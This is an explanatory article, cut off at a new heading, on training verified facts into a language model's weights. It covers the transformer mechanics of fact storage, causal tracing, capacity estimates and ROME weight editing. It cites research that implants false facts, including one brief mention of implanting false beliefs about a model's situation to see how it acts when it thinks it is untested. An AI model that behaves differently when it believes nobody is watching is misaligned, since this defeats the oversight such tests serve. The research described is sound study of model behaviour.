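# Can verified facts be lastingly trained into a language model so that it favours true answers?

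## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how probable each possible next word is, selects one, appends it and repeats. Such models can answer questions about chemistry, law or cooking without looking anything up, because training on very large amounts of text has shaped the numbers that make up the model. Much of what they learn this way is right, but some is out of date, and some repeats errors that were common in the text. One possible remedy is to train statements that people have checked into the model, so that it keeps them permanently and favours true answers in general. Researchers have mostly tested the parts of this idea separately, and mostly with false statements.

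An operator can also put the checked statements into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The statements then affect the model's answers only while they are in the prompt, and they take up memory. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, found that a small model needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory to answer from a prompt of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but under 50 megabytes when the information was stored in the model's own numbers instead.

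### From tokens to probabilities

A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and first turns each input token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models. The largest has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, uses vectors of 6,144 numbers, and passes each vector through 61 layers in sequence. Nearly all current language models share this layered design, called the transformer.

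The vector at each token position is the start of the residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions. If h is the stream as it enters the layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Since each step only adds, the stream at the end equals the initial vector plus everything the layers have written along the way.

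Attention moves information between positions. The token "bridge" alone could refer to any bridge, but if "Golden Gate" appears earlier in the text, attention copies information from those positions into the stream at "bridge". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂, where the matrix W₁ expands the vector, the function σ suppresses weak signals, and the matrix W₂ returns the result to the original size. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the Golden Gate Bridge to explain how this layer can store a fact. In an idealised case, W₁ combines the signals for "Golden Gate" and "bridge" into one strong signal for that particular bridge, and a single large number in W₂ connects it to "in San Francisco". Real models spread such connections over many numbers, and attention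 also recalls some facts, but the idealised case explains why researchers often describe MLP layers as a store of facts.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A token whose score is 3 points higher than another's is about 20 times as probable.

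A language model uses two kinds of number, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, such as the entries of W₁ and W₂, which then stay the same for every prompt. The model computes the activations, such as h, afresh for each text. Training a fact into the model means changing its weights, while putting the fact in the prompt affects only the activations.

### How training changes the weights

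Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The model starts with random weights and predicts the next token of real text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained this way on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text. Continued pretraining uses the same objective on different text, usually to add knowledge of some subject to a finished model.

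Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset consists of prompts with the desired responses. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage mostly shapes how a model responds and adds little raw capability. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, which are scored using a person's preferences or an automatic check, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning can reward correctness if something can check the answer, whereas pretraining and supervised fine-tuning reward agreement with the training text, whether or not it is correct.

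Changing all the weights of a large model, known as full fine-tuning, takes a lot of computing resources, so many of the experiments use LoRA ("low-rank adaptation"), which Hu and colleagues proposed in *LoRA* (2021). It keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction, W′ = W + BA, where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension r, the rank, is small. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 16 needs about 131,000. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but learned less efficiently once the data exceeded its capacity. A modest collection of short facts should fit within that capacity.

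### Two meanings of "distilled"

The word "distilled" has two unrelated uses in this field, both relevant here. A distilled fact is a short, checked statement condensed from a larger body of evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, extracted 312.7 million such statements from about 6.7 million Wikipedia articles. A language model then compared each statement with its source passage and discarded those the passage did not support. When the team checked the extraction by hand on 500 articles, its precision was 94.1 per cent, so even a careful pipeline lets some errors in. "Checked" here means only that the source supports the statement, not that the statement is true. Condensing evidence need not involve a model's weights. *Training the Knowledge Base through Evidence Distillation and Write-Back Enrichment* (2026) describes a "distiller" that merges several documents into one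 compact passage for a searchable database.

Distillation in the other sense is a way of training. A student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model. In context distillation the teacher and the student begin as the same model, but only the teacher sees a certain text c. Both get a question x, and training makes

KL( p_teacher(y | x, c) ‖ p_student(y | x) )

as small as possible, where y is an answer and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If it succeeds, the student answers without the text as the teacher does with it. Someone could therefore train a distilled fact into a model by distillation, by plain fine-tuning or by continued pretraining. A false text would pass from teacher to student in the same way, since nothing in the formula refers to truth.

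### The factual prior

A factual prior is how strongly a model favours an answer before the prompt supplies evidence about it. For example, a model completing the sentence "Most cakes bake at an oven temperature of" might give "350" a probability of 0.5 and then, once "350" is in place, give "°F" a probability of 0.8. The probability of the whole completion is the product, 0.4. If the same calculation gives 0.02 for "450°F", the model favours the true completion over the false one by 20 to 1. Training that raised the ratio to 200 to 1 would strengthen the prior.

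A single pair of completions is weak evidence that a model knows something, because the result can depend on the wording. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) therefore compare every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, across rewordings of the question. For the capital of France, "Paris" and "the city of Paris" should both outrank "London". They score knowledge as the fraction of these pairs that the model ranks correctly. They also found that output probabilities understate what a model knows. A simple classifier that read the model's activations ranked answers better than any method based on output probabilities, with an average relative improvement of 40 per cent.

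Comparing answers in pairs can also overstate how much a model favours the truth. Suppose half the statements on a topic in the training text are correct and the other half are spread evenly over ten different errors. A model that copies those proportions gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. The correct answer then wins every comparison by 10 to 1, even though the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all the errors and calculating the correct answer's share of the total. In one experiment, the model ranked the correct answer first in 87.4 per cent of pairs, but that answer held only 59.0 per cent of the probability.

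### What would count as success

"The model has learned the fact" can mean several things, and tests can separate them. For the fact that most cakes bake at about 350°F, they come to this:

- The model recalls the fact. Asked in any wording how hot the oven should be, it answers 350°F.
- It uses the fact in reasoning. Asked to program a smart oven, it sets a sensible default for cakes without a reminder.
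- It treats the fact as true, and does not merely repeat it as something that a text once stated. Asked to find the mistakes in a correct recipe, it leaves the temperature alone.
- It keeps the fact after later training on, say, contracts or computer code.
- It holds to the fact when a prompt contains a recipe that gives 450°F.
- It becomes more factual on matters that the training never touched, such as the boiling point of ethanol.
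- Its other abilities survive.

A model could meet some of these and fail the rest. After training on one sentence about the right temperature for baking cakes, it might recite the sentence perfectly months and several rounds of training later, but still write the wrong temperature, 450°F, into an oven program. It might also drop the fact as soon as a user objected, or start to mention cakes in answers about metallurgy.

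In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. They then asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A lenient grader accepted any answer that stated the fact, while a strict grader required the right conclusion. When training had only repeated the fact in two fixed formats, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so those models could often state a fact they could not apply.

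A model can also use a fact without treating it as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on many machine-written documents that assumed a false law of gravity, in which the force falls with the cube of the distance. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This result comes from their tests of belief depth, meaning how far an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge. In this literature, "belief" refers to behaviour and internal representation. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, say that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if the fact were true, whether or not the model is conscious.

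The usual tests can also miss damage to other abilities. Sutradhar and Roger compared models before and after training on documents about a single false fact. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than noise, but the models became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. Loss of earlier knowledge through later training is called catastrophic forgetting.

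### Why most experiments use false facts

If a researcher trains a model on documents that say to bake cakes at 350°F, and the model then answers 350°F, this does not show that it learned the answer from the documents, because it would very likely have said the same before. False and invented facts remove most of this ambiguity. Before training on the invented facts, O'Neill and colleagues' model scored 4 per cent on questions about them, and 91 per cent with the fact in the prompt, so training had plenty of room to raise the score.

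A false claim does not guarantee a clean test, because a model may favour it before any training. Slocum and colleagues sorted their false claims into four classes by how plausible a model would find them: plain contradictions of basic science, technical claims that sound right, false accounts of events within the period covered by the training data, and false accounts of later events. Before any training, models often favoured the false accounts of later events. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so the false version, in which the event never happened, looked more likely.

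Researchers can use true facts to test whether training worked if they measure the model before and after. Wang and colleagues continued pretraining a 7-billion-weight model on 20 billion tokens of text written from their Wikipedia facts. Its accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many about obscure subjects, rose from 23.06 to 29.80 per cent. This is direct evidence about recall of true facts, but it doesn't test most of the other conditions.

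Safety researchers also use falsehoods because they want to see how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. Sutradhar and Roger explain that one way to do this is to implant a false belief about the model's situation. Much of the best evidence on trained-in facts comes from work with this aim.

How far such results apply to true facts depends on the fact. A false claim about cakes conflicts with what the model has learned about baking, while a true one agrees with it. If a method can lastingly train in the false claim, the true one should be easier. For an obscure truth, on which the model has no leaning, invented facts are the closer comparison. A truth that contradicts a popular error resembles a plausible falsehood, because training has to override something that many texts assert in both cases.

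Successfully training a false fact into a model suggests that the method instils whatever the documents contain, and is no evidence that the model prefers truth. A test for that preference has to present true and false versions on equal terms. Krestnikov did this by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution a share of 50 per cent. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main comparison, with 86 million weights, gave it 59.0 per cent, and the smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent at every size, slightly below 50 because the false solutions were a little shorter. The models did prefer correct solutions to those produced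 by another false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the difference. These are tiny models doing school mathematics, but the results give no reason to expect next-token training to separate true statements from a coherent set of false ones, so facts have to be checked before training.

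## How a model stores facts in its weights and recalls them

A language model learns many facts during pretraining, and researchers have worked out part of how it stores them in its weights and recalls them. They did this mostly by intervening in small models while they answered simple questions, and by studying tiny transformers they could prove theorems about.

### The MLP layer as keys and values

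The MLP layer's formula, W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂, is easier to interpret as a sum over neurons. Neuron i consists of row i of W₁, written kᵢ, and column i of W₂, written vᵢ. Leaving out the constants b₁ and b₂, a layer with m neurons computes

MLP(h′) = σ(k₁·h′)v₁ + σ(k₂·h′)v₂ + … + σ(kₘ·h′)vₘ

The dot product kᵢ·h′ is large when kᵢ and the incoming vector point in similar directions, and the layer then adds a correspondingly large multiple of vᵢ to the residual stream. If the dot product is small or negative, σ reduces it to roughly zero and the neuron contributes almost nothing. Because this resembles looking something up in a table, researchers call kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value. In the idealised Golden Gate Bridge example, the key is the combined signal for that bridge and the value is "in San Francisco". A real layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream vector has entries, according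 to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) checked what the keys and values in a trained model correspond to. They randomly picked ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, 160 in all, and collected the 25 passages of training text that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every neuron. A neuron in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to passages about television shows.

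To interpret the values, the team multiplied each vᵢ by the matrix the model uses for its final scores, which ranks every token in the vocabulary. They then compared the top token with the word that came next in the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. In the upper layers the two matched for up to 3.5 per cent of neurons, compared with 0.0004 per cent for random guessing. The keys and values are therefore clearly connected, but for the great majority of neurons the value did not give the next word.

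A layer's answer usually comes from many neurons combined. A typical passage activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer as a whole favoured a token that no single neuron ranked first. Most of the patterns concerned wording or topic, so this is weak evidence about facts such as where a building stands.

### Following one fact from subject to answer

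Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked at facts directly. They gave a model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the right continuation is "Seattle", and ran each prompt three times. In the clean run they recorded all the activations. In the corrupted run they added random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model mostly lost track of what the sentence was about. The last run repeated the corrupted one but reset a single activation to its value from the clean run. If that one change brings "Seattle" back, the activation must carry information that the answer depends on. The measure, called the indirect effect, is

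IE = P(answer | corrupted, one activation restored) − P(answer | corrupted)

and the method as a whole is called causal tracing.

The team averaged this over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at only the last token of the subject, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the output of an MLP layer at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with at most 1.6 for attention. The researchers proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model take in the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in the higher layers copies the result to the end of the sentence. They tested this with a direct weight edit, changing a single MLP layer to give a subject a new attribute.

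Causal tracing shows where the information is at each stage, but it shows less about how the model picks "Seattle" from everything else it associates with the Space Needle. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this by blocking parts of the computation in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. They describe the process for the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" as follows.

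1. **Enrichment.** While the model processes the last token of "Beats Music", the early MLP layers add many properties of the company to the residual stream there. For the subject "Iron Man", the tokens that the vector favoured most at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Cancelling ten consecutive early MLP layers cut the share of such related tokens by about 88 per cent, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30 per cent.
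2. **Movement.** Attention brings information to the last position, "by", first from the words that express the relation and then, in higher layers, from the subject. Blocking the path from the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the path from the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and did most harm at earlier layers.
3. **Extraction.** Attention picks the one property that fits the relation, "Apple". In 68.2 per cent of GPT-2 XL's prompts, the top token in what some attention layer wrote at the last position was already the model's final answer. MLP layers did this in 31.3 per cent.

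Just before the extraction step, the right answer ranked on average about 1,000th among the tokens that the subject's vector favoured, so the step has to select it from many candidates. Attention carries information between MLP layers, but its weights also store at least some facts in part. It consists of many units called heads, each with its own weights, and in 30.2 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL some head had weights that linked the subject's tokens directly to the answer.

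It is unclear how far this picture holds for newer models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the causal tracing on 17 models. Small GPT and Llama models behaved much like GPT-2 XL, but in Qwen models restoring the early attention layers helped more than restoring the MLP layers. A second test kept attention at its corrupted values while restoring the rest. This barely reduced recall in the Qwen models, which seemed to contradict the first result. The team judged that the second test suppressed attention too weakly, and a stronger test that zeroed out five layers at a time supported the original finding. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek had made it by further training a Qwen model, so the exception is so far limited to one model family.

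### When the subject's vector already holds the answers

The experiments on GPT-2 XL suggest that the MLP layers store facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that a transformer can instead store facts in the vectors that represent the subjects and use an MLP only to select among them.

Their setting has N subjects and R relations. Each relation, such as "birthplace", pairs every subject at random with a different attribute from one shared pool, so no fact helps to predict another. Earlier theory had assumed that the vectors for subjects are random and fixed. The facts then have to go into the attention or MLP weights, whose number must grow about as fast as the number of facts, N × R. Ravfogel and colleagues let the model learn the subject vectors too. They prove that a transformer with a single layer can then recall every fact with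 vectors of length

d = 6R log N + 1

and with an MLP whose width also grows only as R log N. In the proof, a subject's vector consists of R blocks, one per relation, and each block holds a short code for the right attribute. Since a code of length proportional to log N is enough to tell N attributes apart, squaring the number of subjects only about doubles the length of the vectors. The MLP uses the relation in the question to switch off every block but one.

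This leaves the total storage about the same as before, because the model needs a vector for each subject and the table of vectors holds N × d numbers. The facts are still in the weights, specifically in the table that turns tokens into vectors.

Ordinary training produced the same kind of solution. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, a model that could learn its subject vectors memorised everything once each vector had 128 numbers, while a model with fixed random vectors needed 512. With a small MLP, the vector length needed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the vectors were learned, and in proportion to the number of subjects when they were fixed.

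The most direct evidence comes from a transfer test by Ravfogel and colleagues, who trained a model, froze its MLP and drew a new set of random facts. They then replaced the old subject vectors with ones calculated to represent the new facts in the format the model had learned. The frozen MLP gave correct answers for a substantial share of the new facts without further training, which it could not have done if it had memorised the old pairs.

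When models had too little room, with vectors of 24 to 48 numbers, 78 to 84 per cent of their errors gave an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation. This is like answering a question about a person's birthplace with the city where that person works. By chance, only 0.37 per cent of errors would be of this kind.

All of this happened in one layer, with random facts and a single token for each subject. Real names usually take several tokens, so no single entry in the token table can hold everything about a person. In pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues could only test whether the answer can be read from the subject's vector. They used a benchmark built from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and kept only facts that the models could already recall. A linear map from the vector ranked the right answer first in 53 to 55 per cent of cases, while always guessing the most common answer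 was right in 14 to 18 per cent. The map worked best about three-quarters of the way through the layers. The map's accuracy does not prove that the model itself retrieves the answer in the same way.

The two accounts may well describe different stages of the same process. The blocking experiments of 2023 suggest that the early MLP layers of a deep model assemble the enriched vector. Later layers may then need only to select from it. Nobody has yet shown that a large pretrained model divides the process this way.

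### Building a fact store by hand

Researchers can also test whether MLP layers can store facts efficiently by calculating the weights directly, without training. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest design. Suppose the facts include "Jack was born in Boston". One neuron's key is the sum of the vectors for "Jack" and for every relation that links Jack to Boston, and its value is the vector for "Boston". All the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the dot product of any vector with itself is 1 and with any other is 0. If the input is "Jack" plus "was born in", the neuron matches both parts and gets 1 + 1 = 2, which the activation function squares to give Boston a score of 4. This is the highest score, because any other city gets only 2 in total, with 1 from a neuron that matches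 "Jack" and 1 from a neuron that matches "was born in" for whoever was born there.

The design is easy to follow but very wasteful. It uses three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer, so 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers would take 3 million neurons. Better constructions let facts share neurons. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, use

MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

where A and G are random matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. This gives every stored key a characteristic pattern across the neurons. The matrix B links each key's pattern to the right value, and since B is just the sum of these links, one can write it down at once. When a key comes in, its own value comes out strongly, and values that belong to other keys come out weakly as interference.

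What matters is the margin, the amount by which the right value outscores its closest rival. For F facts, m neurons and vectors of length d that point evenly in all directions, Garcia and colleagues prove that the margin is at least

1 − C√(F log F / (md))

where C is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is interference. Since the number of weights grows as md, the number of facts can grow almost in proportion to the number of weights before interference drowns the signal. As the number of facts grows, no design can do better than this by more than a constant factor, because specifying which of F answers belongs to each of F keys takes about F log F bits.

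A model may not reliably recall a fact that its MLP stores, because attention never isolates the subject perfectly and so gives the MLP a slightly wrong key. Garcia and colleagues put MLPs of different widths into a small transformer. Each MLP held all its facts as soon as every margin was above zero, but the transformer recalled them reliably only when the margins were well above zero. An earlier paper by much of the same team, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), describes this as a trade-off between how many facts an MLP holds and how well a transformer can use them. The team also replaced the whole MLP of a one-layer transformer with one that stored different facts. The transformer then gave the new facts, and its prediction error on other tokens rose by only about 3 per cent.

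This is the reverse of the transfer test by Ravfogel and colleagues, who kept the MLP and replaced the subject vectors. Both arrangements work in small transformers, and which one a model learns depends at least partly on whether training can change the subject vectors.

### Where fine-tuning puts a new fact

The experiments on GPT-2 XL concern facts learned in pretraining, but adding verified facts to a finished model would rely on later training. In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) studied where models store facts learned this way. They fine-tuned four models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, on 1,000 invented film records. Each was written in five article-style sentences and five question-and-answer forms. For example, the models learned which real actors had starred together in the invented films.

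Restoring an activation, as in causal tracing, overwrites everything that earlier layers added to it. Nief and colleagues avoided this with dynamic weight grafting. They ran the original model but switched to the fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens, or only in chosen layers and components. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers added, and the graft changes only what the model adds from there on. If the model then names the right co-star, the grafted weights are enough to supply the fact.

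Using the fine-tuned weights at just two places, the first actor's name and the last token before the answer, recovered all or nearly all of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. The team counted an answer as correct if it was among the five most probable tokens. With the fine-tuned weights everywhere except those two places, accuracy was close to zero. The new facts therefore reach the answer by two routes:

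- In enrichment, the model adds the fact to the residual stream while it processes the actor's name, as in the earlier account.
- In recall, the model retrieves the fact at the last token, just before it answers, even if the stream at the actor's name holds nothing about the new film.

Sometimes one route was enough for a correct answer. The recall route alone gave 53 per cent accuracy in Gemma, compared with 100 per cent for the fully fine-tuned model. The enrichment route alone gave 28 per cent in GPT-2 XL. Llama 3 and Gemma had much stronger recall routes than the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

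To find out which components recall depends on, the researchers used the reversal curse, in which a model trained only on sentences of the form "A starred with B" usually fails when the question starts from B. They compared models trained in one direction with models trained in both, so that the main difference was the missing link from B to A and not the style of the sentences. Most of that difference was in the last quarter of the layers, in the MLP layers and the matrix through which attention writes to the residual stream.

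The results were similar when fine-tuning gave real actors the wrong co-stars in real films, overwriting facts the model may already have known. A true statement that has to replace a popular error may therefore be stored by the same routes as one on a subject new to the model. A new fact can also be stored in more than one place in the weights, so disabling one route does not necessarily remove it. However, the facts and sentences were very uniform, and the training was heavy enough to cause some catastrophic forgetting. With gentler training and ordinary text mixed in, the pattern was similar, but each route on its own became less accurate.

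### How many facts fit

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can hold. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a place of work. They turned these details into short biographies using randomly chosen sentence templates, then trained models on these biographies alone, starting from random weights.

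Allen-Zhu and Li generated the facts at random, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. A choice among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so one of 300 universities takes about 8.2 bits and one of 67,200 birth dates about 16. The place of work follows from the employer, so it adds no information. The other five attributes come to about 47 bits per person. After training, they used the accuracy of the model's predictions to calculate the smallest number of bits it must have stored, and divided this by the number of weights.

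The models stored close to 2 bits of knowledge per weight across a wide range of sizes and shapes, provided that each fact had appeared about 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could store 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, while the weights themselves take up 16 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format. The 2-gigabyte figure is extrapolated from smaller models. The researchers estimate that even 7 billion weights could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

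How much of this capacity a model uses depends on its training. With 100 appearances per fact instead of 1,000, the models stored only about 1 bit per weight. Compressing the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce the stored knowledge, but compressing them to 4 bits left 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. With 1,000 appearances, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Adding a special token at the start of every useful passage, much like a website's name at the top of its pages, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one, although the models were given no explanation of the token.

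In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per weight, or 3.6 gigabytes for 8 billion weights. They trained GPT-style models of several sizes on uniformly random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. Their figure therefore counts all memorised information, whether or not anyone could ask about it. Allen-Zhu and Li count information that the model has tied to a name and can supply across many wordings, so the two figures should differ somewhat. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines them into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

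The same paper cites a much less optimistic 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues, who counted facts instead of bits. They estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion weights to memorise everything in Wikidata, a large public database of facts, in 100 passes.

A model with 8 billion weights has ample room for a modest set of checked facts. At 50 bits each, 10,000 facts need 500,000 bits, or 250,000 weights at 2 bits per weight. If the same model stored only the 312.7 million statements that Wang and colleagues extracted from Wikipedia, it would have about 51 bits for each. For smaller collections, these results suggest that repetition and the surrounding training text matter far more than capacity.

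### What "stored in the weights" means

A fact is stored in a model's weights if the model's factual prior favours the right answer over its rivals. This definition describes the behaviour of the whole model and does not imply that the fact is stored in one particular place. Allen-Zhu and Li trained some models without any MLP layers, and these also stored close to 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. MLP layers may hold most of the facts in the models that researchers have traced, but other weights can store facts too.

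A wrong answer also does not prove that a fact is missing. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the MLP held every fact from the start and never changed. Each prompt gave two examples of a hidden relation, as in "Albert Einstein, Germany; Isaac Newton, England; Marie Curie, …", and the model had to work out the relation and complete the last pair. It first had to learn which tokens to attend to, and as few as eight training examples were often enough for this. Fine-tuning that appears to teach a fact may sometimes only improve the model's access to a fact it already stored.

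A model may be unable to reason with a fact that it can recall. Ravfogel and colleagues studied chained questions, such as who someone's wife's mother is. To answer without intermediate steps, their transformers needed either an MLP as wide as the number of stored facts or subject vectors whose length grew exponentially with the number of links. When they could write down the wife's name first, they needed little more than for a question with one link. This may partly explain why some models that O'Neill and colleagues trained could state facts that they could not apply.

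None of these mechanisms depends on whether a fact is true, and nothing in a key, a value or a block of a subject's vector marks its content as correct. The biographies were invented, the random pairings could not be true of anything, and the wrong co-stars were stored in the weights by the same two routes as the invented films.

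## Changing a stored fact by editing the weights directly

If an MLP layer stores facts as key-value pairs, an editor can correct a fact by calculating and applying the weight change that would replace its value, without training the model on any text. The best-known method for this kind of direct weight edit is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues built to test their conclusions from causal tracing.

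### Deriving the ROME edit

ROME changes only the matrix W₂ of one MLP layer, called W here. "Key" and "value" now refer to whole vectors, not single neurons. The key k is the vector of neuron activations that W multiplies at the last token of a subject. The value is the result, Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

Suppose the layer already stores many pairs. Let the keys be the columns of a matrix K and the matching values the columns of V. Meng and colleagues assume that pretraining has made the total squared error ‖WK − V‖² as small as possible. Its derivative is then zero, which gives

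WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. The edited matrix Ŵ should keep this error as small as it can, but it must also satisfy Ŵk\* = v\*, where k\* is the key of the subject to be edited and v\* is its new value. The standard technique for minimising under a condition is to add the condition to the error with an unknown multiplier, here a vector Λ:

½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk\* − v\*)

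Setting the derivative with respect to Ŵ to zero gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. It remains to multiply by the inverse of C and choose Λ so that the condition holds:

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the new value and the old one. The row (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ determines how strongly the edit responds to each key, and the denominator is a number that scales the edit to close the gap exactly. The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning that it is one column multiplied by one row, so all its rows are multiples of the same row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how this regularity can help identify the edited layer.

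Nobody can list every key that a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the activations on a sample of Wikipedia text. They obtain k\* by averaging over texts in which the subject follows a few random tokens. They find v\* by gradient descent, the method of small adjustments also used in ordinary training, but they adjust only this vector until the model gives the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" close to those it gave before the edit, so that it still describes the subject as the same kind of thing.

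### What happens to other keys

For any other key k, the formula gives

Ŵk = Wk + (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Its value therefore moves in the same direction as the edited one, by a fraction that measures how far the two keys overlap.

In a two-dimensional example, the first number of a value stands for Seattle and the second for Paris. W has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), and C is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), and another Seattle landmark has the key (0.6, 0.8). W maps both keys to the value (1, 0), which stands for Seattle.

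To change the Space Needle's stored location to Paris, we set v\* = (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1), and the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0). The Space Needle's value is now (0, 1), as intended. The other landmark's key overlaps with the Space Needle's by 0.6, so its value moves by 0.6 × (−1, 1) to (0.4, 0.6), which also leans towards Paris. The key (0, 1), which is at right angles to the edited key, keeps its old value of (0.5, 0).

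In a real model, C reduces this kind of damage because it is large in directions that many old keys use, so C⁻¹ makes the edit weak there. Suppose k\* is (1, 1), and C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere because old keys use the first direction much more. The value for the key (1, 0) then moves by 10 per cent of the gap, and the value for (0, 1) moves by 90 per cent. If C were the identity matrix, each would move by half the gap.

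To measure the effect on real facts, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each pair a true statement with a false replacement. They report three scores:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one.
- The paraphrase score is the same measure for rewordings of the prompt.
- The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the correct answer still beats the new one.

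In GPT-2 XL, single ROME edits scored 100 per cent for efficacy and 96.4 for paraphrases. They scored 75.4 for neighbours, which are similar subjects that the edit should leave unchanged, down from 78.1 before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100 per cent efficacy, but scored only 40.4 for neighbours. These scores only check which of two answers is more probable, so a model can pass while giving a third. Each edit also works in only one direction, so changing where the Space Needle stands does not change the answer to a question about Seattle's famous landmark.

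### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

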